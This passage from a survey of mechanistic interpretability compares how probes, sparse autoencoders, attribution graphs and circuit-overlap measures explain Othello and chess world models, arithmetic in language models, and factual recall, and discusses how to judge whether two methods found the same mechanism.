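If the model does use local rules, it may not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues applied the board probe and the model's output matrix to each layer and noted which first gave a fully correct answer. From about move 30, the legal moves were often all correct at an earlier layer than the board was, and increasingly so towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112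 errors, so the model seems to keep using it alongside other methods.

Another test of a world model is whether the network treats a board the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. According to Cao and colleagues, a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games fails this test, because it accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games does not have this fault. Yuan and Søgaard re-examined the world-model hypothesis in 2025, but they too used probes to read the board from the activations, which does not test for this consistency.

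### Editing a chess model

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) directly compared edits based on probes with edits based on SAEs. They trained a 12-layer transformer on chess games and found that different sequences of moves leading to the same board produced more similar activations than unrelated positions did. The difference grew from between half and one standard deviation in early layers to more than five in the last ones. One would expect this if the model gradually replaces the history of the game with the current board.

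Each edit was meant to remove the piece that would make the model's most probable move. The test then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that were legal without that piece. Edits with a linear probe raised this to an average of 88.8%, while edits based on SAEs reached about 41%.

The SAE edits were almost useless, although the paper's abstract makes them sound partly successful by presenting these figures as success rates. The unedited model also scored 41.0%, because it typically gave about 60% of its probability to its top move and most of the rest to moves that remained legal when the piece was gone. The improvement was statistically significant only because the team made hundreds of thousands of edits.

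The linear probe's vector changed the model's top choice 99.95% of the time, while a random vector of the same length changed it 1.25% of the time.

Davis and colleagues suspect that their SAEs failed because training does not encourage features that match individual pieces and squares. That may be part of the problem, but it can't explain another of their results. They trained linear probes on the SAE's features, and even the best of these only matched the probe on the model's third layer. In matrix form, an SAE's reconstruction is x̂ = D f + b, with feature strengths f and directions D. If a linear probe W could read the board from the reconstruction, then

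W x̂ = (W D) f + W b

would be an equally good linear probe on the features. Mixing pieces together in one feature would not prevent this. Either the SAEs lost information about the board, or the probes on their features did not learn to use it.

The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on another chess model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, so the failure is probably not general. Davis and colleagues also combined many features into one vector, either with the trained probe or by averaging the difference between positions with and without the piece, instead of editing individual features chosen for what they represent. Their result is evidence against those two methods but leaves open whether a better SAE would allow precise edits.

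### A missed variable or an assembled one

There are two ways to interpret the difference between the probes and the dictionaries. The model may have a variable for each square that later layers use but SAEs fail to isolate. Or it may have many smaller variables, each about a local pattern, which the probe adds up to get the state of a square that the model never represents separately.

On the first interpretation, the sparsity penalty may be responsible. As with the double curve neuron in InceptionV1, an SAE with enough spare features can lower its penalty by using one feature instead of two for a common combination, such as "C4 is mine" with "D4 is yours". It would then produce features for configurations even if the model stored every square separately. The shared structure that Lee and colleagues found also fits this interpretation, since there is no obvious reason for unrelated local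 patterns to be organised by square and state.

On the second interpretation, the probes' high accuracy is less impressive than it seems. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on up to 3.5 million games, with the correct board as the target. A feature that is active when a certain diagonal makes C1 legal also indicates who owns the discs on that diagonal. A probe could combine hundreds of such features to recover the state of each square, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their reconstruction rule.

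A successful edit doesn't establish whether later layers read the probe's direction or separate features that overlap with it, although researchers often cite such edits as evidence that the model uses the probed variable. Suppose the model has ten separate features that each imply "C4 is mine", and each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the probe's direction. Adding a vector of length α along that direction changes all ten by 0.3α. Later layers that read only those ten features may then behave as if C4 had changed owner.

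The specialised neurons are also compatible with both interpretations. A neuron that detects a legal move along one diagonal has to respond to that diagonal, even if it gets its information from a complete and tidy representation of the board. Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that the neurons do use such a representation. They used the board probes to infer which squares a neuron responds to from its input weights, and their decision trees tended to pick out the same squares. This suggests that the neurons take their input from the probe directions, but the overlap was partial.

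It would help to separate what an SAE captures from what it leaves out. Any activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and an error term:

x = x̂ + e

Cao and colleagues' pairs of moves, in which only one move flips a chosen disc, are well suited to this. Researchers could patch only e from one case into the other, then only x̂, and look at the model's predictions for moves whose legality depends on that disc. The SAE has missed the variable if patching e shifts these predictions to match the other case, and has captured it, though perhaps spread over many features, if patching x̂ does so.

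A second intervention could then show whether the model uses the states of individual squares or the local patterns. The board probes distinguish three states on each of 64 squares, which takes at most 128 independent directions in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers could remove only the part of a configuration feature that lies outside the span of those directions. This should make little difference if later layers use only the square states. If they use the pattern, moves along its line should become less likely, but other moves that depend on the same discs should not.

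The layer tested would have to come before the features for legal moves, because those features would affect the output under either interpretation. Positions before and after move 30 would also need separate tests, because the model may rely on the board early in the game and on shortcuts later.

Zhang has come closest to this kind of experiment. Changing individual dictionary features in the 6×6 model, including features for the board state, influenced the model's predictions, which shows that it uses some of them. To show that a feature represents a whole square, one would have to find that the same edit changes which moves the model predicts are legal along every line through that square.

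## Addition and factual recall: accounts that changed with the method

The descriptions of curve detectors, induction heads and the name-selection circuit stayed recognisable as methods changed, but the accounts of addition and factual recall changed more. Each new method produced a noticeably different explanation of how language models add. Successive methods located stored facts in the last, the middle and the first layers of the networks studied.

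### Adding with rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory. They focused on Llama3-8B and also studied Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, the "=" sign. MLPs in the middle and late layers then produce the answer there.

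About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for this. Many respond to simple patterns in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit them. One neuron in layer 24, for example, fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or falls within a certain range. The researchers called the collection a "bag of heuristics", a phrase also used for Othello-GPT.

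For example, suppose that for 36 + 59, one group of neurons promotes answers from 90 to 99 and another promotes answers that end in 5. Neither group singles out one answer, but 95 is the only number that both promote.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into types of heuristic by comparing the prompts that activated each neuron with the prompts that each heuristic should cover. They matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one type. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. This is good evidence that the neurons are specialised. The 91% match is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the researchers devised the types after looking at the neurons.

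### Adding with circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated the residual stream at a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a fitted matrix C. Each period gives a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. The term a adds a straight line, which stretches the circles into a kind of helix.

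To test whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers when it adds, researchers patched the vector from the fitted helix into a prompt with a different first number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21. Patching in the real activation raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

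Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, using the "Clock" algorithm that earlier researchers had described in small transformers trained on modular addition. For 36 + 59, it would add these fractions of a turn:

| Period of the circle | 36 | 59 | Total, without full turns | What this implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | it is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
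| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | it is about 95 |

On the largest circle, consecutive numbers such as 94, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could make them hard to tell apart. They are well separated on the smaller circles.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the final position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. How MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix is less clear, because adding two angles requires products, as in the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model computes them. Their evidence about the representations before and after the addition is strong, but their evidence about the algorithm that connects them is much weaker.

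### Adding with a lookup table

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has two main paths. On one, features for approximate size lead to features for "add something near 36 to something near 60", then to "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for the final digits lead to features for "add something ending in 6 to something ending in 9", then to "the sum ends in 5". The two paths combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, which the graph does not contain.

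Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature because it acts like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. It is also active in texts that contain no explicit addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There it helps predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This result supports the label well, because the new final digit follows from the label and the researchers did not have to search for an effect.

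The feature can also contribute to a larger calculation. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 as an intermediate result, and the model answers 27.

### An addition module for months and numbers

In May 2026, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* described a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The full study is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not move halfway round a 12-month circle, even though language models represent the months in a circle and small transformers can do modular addition on circles.

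Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching activations between tasks at layer 18. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February", and activations from a question about August made it complete an unrelated sum with 14 or with 114, which they call an echo. The model also computed the right sum for many month questions that it answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October". Patching from these questions into addition prompts produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The circle of months exists at the position of the month's name, but at the final position, where the addition takes place, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

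They traced the addition at layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's place on a circle with that period. Two neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just these two shifted probability to neighbouring answers, which for 36 + 59 would presumably make 94 and 96 more likely.

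This work may also supply part of the step missing from the helix account. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the residual stream, g and u are the neuron's two input directions, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. On the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input through g and the other through u, a convenient way to form the products the identity requires. On ordinary sums, however, the readings through g and u both responded to both numbers in all 28 neurons, so this simple account does not straightforwardly apply to 36 + 59.

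The researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size to steer the model to a chosen sum, and Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the explanation incomplete. The ablation evidence that the neurons matter is stronger than the steering evidence that the circles account for everything later layers use.

### Where the accounts of addition conflict

The four studies used different units and only partly the same models:

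| Study | Models | Main unit | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | neuron | many rules each promote some answers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | helix | rotation on several circles |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | transcoder feature | a rough sum meets a final digit |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | circle and group of neurons | each group adds on its own circle |

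Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that receives an input proportional to cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) and fires only near the peak is both a heuristic for sums that end in 5 and a neuron that reads the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such waves to the inputs of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons. With all other neurons replaced by their averages, the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J, so both teams were probably describing many of the same neurons.

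The two accounts still differ on whether those neurons form a system. Rotation works for every pair of numbers only if the neurons for each circle cover it fairly evenly, whereas a collection of separate rules could work well for some sums and badly for others. When Llama3-8B got an answer wrong, it had no shortage of relevant neurons, but together they boosted the correct answer slightly less than usual, which is consistent with both accounts. The way the 28 neurons' outputs combine is evidence for a system, at least in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

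Lookup-table features seem to conflict with rotation more directly, because a table needs an entry for each pair of digits while rotation treats all pairs alike. Here the method may be partly responsible. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. If the information about the two numbers reaches it separately, its input before the threshold is a sum p(a) + q(b), and therefore

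f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9)

A transcoder feature that adds a separate contribution from each number and fires when the total is positive cannot detect "ends in 5" in a single step. If it fires for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, both totals are positive. The totals for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature fires for a sum that doesn't end in 5. The transcoder therefore needs intermediate features for narrower cases, which are the lookup-table features.

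The ordinary neurons in GPT-J are under the same constraint, so a lookup table could be real in some models. Llama's gated neurons are not, because they multiply. Training a transcoder on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B could therefore help show whether the method itself creates the table. If the transcoder produced lookup-table features where the model has a few neurons with period 10, the table and the circle would be two descriptions of the same computation, and the table would have separate entries because of the transcoder.

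The general location and broad causal pattern have survived all these changes. Attention heads move the numbers to the final position, where MLPs compute the approximate size and various remainders in parallel, then combine them. The units have changed with nearly every study, and the algorithm is still unsettled. Even the list of circles depends on the researchers' choices. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a period of 100 partly because people count in tens, while Feucht and colleagues tried every period up to 150 and also recovered 20 and 50.

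### Facts in the last layers, or the middle ones

A fact such as the location of the Space Needle seems like something a network might keep in one place. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for that place in BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they scored each MLP neuron by

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

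where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is a fraction α of that value. The score adds up the neuron's effect as its activation rises from zero to normal. They then kept only neurons that scored highly on many different wordings of the same fact, which removes neurons that respond to the phrasing.

This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Dai and colleagues adjusted the cutoff until the average was between two and five, so the number four is a result of their choice rather than a finding about BERT. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The neurons clearly contribute to recall, but about 71% of the probability remained without them, so they can't be the only place where BERT stores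 the fact.

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which pointed to earlier layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the method and test what follows from it. Causal tracing is a form of denoising. Researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence, then restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers:

tracing effect = P(answer | noise, activations restored) − P(answer | noise)

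In Meng and colleagues' example, noise on "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Averaged over many facts, the effect was largest in early to middle MLP layers. They used this result to choose where their editing method, ROME, would change a model's weights. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the default is layer 6.

The conflict with knowledge neurons arises partly because the teams examined different positions. Dai and colleagues examined neurons only at the blank, where the model produces its answer, while causal tracing covers every position, including the subject's name. A model could look up a fact at the name and use later neurons at the blank to express it.

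### When an edit works in the wrong place

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The correlation between success and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

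Tracing may have predicted little because the edits succeeded so often. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at the other layers tested, except the last. Success therefore varied little within most layers, and the failures at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. The original inference still fails, because if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is not good evidence that the fact was stored there.

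Hase and colleagues also devised a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing results partly predicted success on this task, but always editing an early to middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Causal tracing finds activations that carry information about the answer, but these can be several layers after the weights that supplied it. An edit can also override a fact without changing the weights that produced it. An activation's importance at one layer therefore doesn't show that the fact is stored in that layer's weights, or that those are the weights to edit.

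### Facts in the first layer

Christensen and Smith looked for facts in the weights. They applied the parameter decomposition that had recovered induction in their toy model to GPT-2 small, using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active on these sentences. Of those in the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name ("obe" and "Bryant") and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions for one athlete in the original model made it much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other athlete. They also checked the suppression on 100 synthetic examples. They suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP layer.

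The subcomponents may instead recognise the names. Suppose one of them only signals to later layers that "Woods" is part of a well-known golfer's name. Removing it would stop the model from recalling his sport, but also his nationality and every other fact it had learned about him. A decomposition based on one sentence about each man can't distinguish recognising the person from recalling his sport.

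Christensen and Smith note that the edited model still completes "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", and conclude that they removed only the link from athlete to sport. But that prompt requires the model to produce the name rather than read it, so a damaged name detector would not affect the answer. Asking the edited model for other facts about Woods would be a better test. If it still gave his nationality correctly, the case that the first layer stores a fact about golf would be much stronger.

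The three locations could all be part of one process. The first MLP layer might detect a name, the middle layers might retrieve stored facts about whatever it refers to, and the last layers might select the relevant answer. Damage at any stage would impair recall, and each method might be most sensitive to a different stage. This is only a conjecture, because the studies used BERT, GPT-J and GPT-2 small, and nobody has shown all three stages for the same facts in any one of these models.

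Researchers use attribution graphs to study the intermediate steps in recalling a fact, rather than where the fact is stored. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, but it does not identify the weights that connect Texas with Austin. Researchers can therefore no longer assign recall to a simple location or treat the individual neuron as its obvious unit, and they had never worked out an algorithm for it in as much detail as they had for induction.

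### What a list of survivors leaves out

Curve detectors and induction heads are well known partly because they held up, so they can't show how often early interpretability results hold up. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that researchers propose 100 mechanisms, and later teams retest the 20 most famous and confirm 15. A list of survivors would contain only the 15 successes. Even the full set of retests would give a success rate of 75%, but if only 16 of the other 80 mechanisms would pass, the true rate is 31%.

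Besides fame, ease of testing acts as a filter, since mechanisms with clean tests are easier to find and to find again with another method. Researchers can test induction on random tokens, curve detectors on computer-drawn arcs, and addition on every sum of two small numbers. They can't generate tests of factual recall as easily, because a model has to have learned each fact separately.

New methods also work better on some cases than others. Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a "biased sample". They found features for planned words in only about half the rhyming poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks the features. If an old method and a new one tend to work on the same behaviours, their agreement on those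 behaviours is little evidence about the rest.

Whether a claim counts as having survived also depends on how precisely it is stated. The claim about induction survived after researchers relaxed it from matching tokens to matching several kinds of feature. By a similarly generous standard, the claim that MLP layers help models recall facts has survived since 2021. Some of the agreement on MLP layers comes from the choice of what to measure, because Dai and colleagues scored only MLP neurons and Hase and colleagues traced only MLP layers. The claim that some heads are devoted entirely to induction would count as a failure if it were judged as strictly as claims about where facts are stored.

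A fairer estimate would start from every circuit published in a particular year, or from another list that wasn't selected for success. Researchers would write down the components, roles and causal relations claimed for each circuit before applying a new method, then publish the failures along with the matches.

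## How to judge that two methods found the same mechanism

To count fairly which mechanisms survive a change of method, researchers need a rule for deciding when two descriptions match. Several tests exist, and a pair of descriptions can pass one and fail another. The table lists the tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it compares | What a match can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated activations | when two units are active | part of a functional role: what the unit responds to |
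| Cosine between directions | where two units lie in activation space | the same component |
| Subspace overlap | the region that two groups of units span | the same component, taken as a group |
| Overlap of circuit edges | which parts are connected | the same components with the same connections |
| Equal effects under matched interventions | how changes to the units alter the output | the same role, or the same causal-relational pattern if the changes cover several parts |
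| Shared predictions on new inputs | what two accounts imply about untested cases | that the role or pattern holds beyond the prompts used to find it |

The order is rough because the tests measure different things. Two accounts could agree about every intervention and prediction but share no components.

### Comparing units one at a time

If f and g are the activations of two units over the same tokens, their correlation is

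r = cov(f, g) / (σ_f σ_g)

where σ is the standard deviation. Counting how often both units are on or off would be misleading. The most reproducible features studied by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fire on an average of 0.44% of tokens, so two unrelated features of this kind would both be silent more than 99% of the time. Correlation corrects for this, but it covers only what a unit responds to. Two features could fire on exactly the same open brackets while one raises the score of "]" and the other has no effect on the output.

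Cosine similarity compares the directions themselves:

cos(d, e) = d · e / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so researchers first have to pair them up. They either match each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary or find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A common cutoff for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7. This is far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.14. But it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, at which half of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector.

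A neuron is one axis of activation space, so its cosine with an SAE feature is the neuron's entry in the feature's normalised direction. This comparison is missing from the SAE study of InceptionV1's curve detectors, but it would be easy to add. A high cosine would show that a feature and a neuron are nearly the same component, but not that later layers use them in the way either study proposed.

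### Two dictionaries for one plane

Suppose dictionary A has four features in a plane, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and dictionary B has four in the same plane, at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Each feature is 45 degrees from the nearest feature in the other dictionary, so every best match has a cosine similarity of 0.71.

Both dictionaries can still represent every point in the plane exactly. For example, a point at 20 degrees, one unit from the centre, has coordinates (0.94, 0.34). In dictionary A, it is 0.94 times the 0-degree feature plus 0.34 times the 90-degree feature. In dictionary B, it is 0.91 times the 45-degree feature plus 0.42 times the 315-degree feature. Both dictionaries use two features to represent this point.

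Subspace overlap detects this agreement. Let Q_A and Q_B be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, each with k dimensions. Then

overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / k

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Here Q_AᵀQ_B has four entries of size 0.71, whose squares add up to 2, and k is 2, so the overlap is 1. With points spread evenly round a circle, the tests give:

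| Test | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| Correlation between nearest features | 0.59 |
| Best cosine | 0.71 |
| Subspace overlap | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 for both |

The cosine just passes the usual cutoff of 0.7, but only because the example has two dimensions. In three dimensions, a dictionary with six features, two pointing in opposite directions along each of three perpendicular axes, can be rotated so that every feature's best match has a cosine of only 0.67. A researcher using the cutoff would then conclude that the original and rotated dictionaries had nothing in common.

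Whether A and B are equally good depends on the data. If the points lie only at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, A needs one feature for each point and B needs two, so a sparsity penalty favours A. If the points are spread evenly, the penalty favours neither, and the random starting values determine which one results.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial version of this problem. They made activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and trained SAEs on them with different random seeds. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time.

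In GPT-2, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that learn different features may still find the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer and called a feature unstable if at most 5% of the other SAEs contained a match. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. However, by their measure of effective dimension, these features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would also capture about 60% of any other set of directions, so this is weaker evidence of a shared region than a perfect overlap in a plane would be.

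Subspace overlap is informative only for small groups of features chosen in advance. A complete dictionary with thousands of features normally spans the whole activation space, so two such dictionaries would overlap perfectly even if their features were unrelated.

### How much dictionaries differ

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M to measure how many features both would learn. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if the best one-to-one matchings of encoder and decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Of the 32,768 features, 42% were shared. In a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

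Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a clear meaning doesn't indicate that another run would find the same feature.

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not canonical units of analysis. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of that work, features change with dictionary size, and features from different dictionaries can be merged. Paulo and Belrose also point to evidence that a further SAE can break features into more specific ones. The choice of dictionary therefore affects the units in more ways than feature splitting.

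In the main GPT-2 experiment, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. A mechanism built from stable features is thus a better candidate to keep, although stability alone doesn't make a description accurate. SAEs with an ordinary ReLU and sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed activations less accurately than the main design at a similar sparsity.

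An induction feature's role can recur across training runs even when it is unclear whether its direction does. In a small 2026 experiment, one researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that fires on the second occurrence of a recently used word. The researcher retrained the SAE with two other seeds, and each time the five features with the highest induction scores included one that fit this description. The feature's number in the dictionary changed each time, as expected, because the order is arbitrary. The researcher did not report the cosines between these features, so we don't know whether their directions are the same.

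The choice of ablation also changed which head seemed responsible. Zero ablation of head 3 reduced the original feature's activation by 57%, while mean ablation increased it by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14%. The zero-ablation result alone would have supported a simple circuit from one head to one feature. Several heads may each contribute a little, or other heads may compensate when one is ablated.

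### Comparing circuits by their edges

For a circuit described as a set of connections, the usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index:

J(C₁, C₂) = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

The overlap between two circuits can be measured by intersection over union, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If each circuit contains a random fraction p of the network's edges, the expected value is about p/(2 − p), so larger circuits overlap more by chance.

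Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether low overlap between circuits means that they work differently. They gave five Pythia models an induction task in which the model must predict D after "A B C D … A B C". The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare words to common ones, or from a mixture. ACDC, an automated method, then removed connections that barely affected the output. Three runs for each model and token condition produced 75 circuits.

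In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Random circuits of the same size would score about 0.014, so the overlap was well above chance, but most edges differed. Two runs on the same band scored only 0.39, so the edge differences alone don't show that the model copies rare and common words differently.

The researchers then tested what the differing edges did. They started with the edges common to all conditions, added those unique to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy:

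transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on the edges' own band

A value near 1 means that the edges help all bands equally. The results ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In the largest model, all 25 heads that showed the standard induction attention pattern were in the part common to every condition. The core of the induction circuit was therefore much more stable than the complete list of edges.

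To check whether these tests would detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The circuits for copying and recall had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.14 by chance, and the edges unique to one task did not help with the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that differ this much.

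Low overlap can also occur when a model handles variants of one task differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from variants of the same task overlapped little and failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on one another's prompts. The failure to transfer is better evidence of a difference in how the model handles the variants than the low overlap is.

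Makou and colleagues also compared ACDC with a method that ranks edges by their effect, as estimated from gradients. Circuits of equal size from the two methods had Jaccard indices between 0.28 and 0.60. Comparing edges is fair only if both circuits work, and the gradient-based circuits performed poorly at that size. In the four larger models, they reached an accuracy of at most 0.15, while the ACDC circuits reached at least 0.88. The partial overlap is therefore weaker evidence of two valid descriptions than it seems.

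How complete a circuit looks also depends on which connections researchers keep when they test it. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected head or MLP, rather than only the selected edges, raised the accuracy of the common core by as much as 0.85. Two circuits can therefore look equally complete because the test restores connections that neither includes.

### Many perfect explanations of a tiny network

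Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to check exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

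Researchers also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could carry out their steps. Both algorithms fitted, and there were 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

XOR is easy to explain in many ways because it has only four input combinations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model's behaviour on varied text should also rule out many candidates. But larger networks had more explanations when the task stayed the same, so size alone won't narrow them down. Two methods can therefore both report a perfect explanation and still disagree about the components and the algorithm.

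### Causal abstraction

Comparing algorithms rather than parts requires a precise account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Causal abstraction provides one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it using a low-level model L, here the network, and a high-level model H, the algorithm:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

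The function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change i to the network into a change to the algorithm. The equation means that making the change i to the network, running it and translating the result with τ gives the same answer as making the change ω(i) to the algorithm and running it.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. Variable B₁ records whether the first two inputs are equal, B₂ does the same for the last two, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ agree. A network can represent B₁ with two neurons:

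h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If the inputs are equal, both neurons are zero; otherwise, exactly one is positive. So h₁ = h₂ in the network corresponds to B₁ = 1 in the algorithm.

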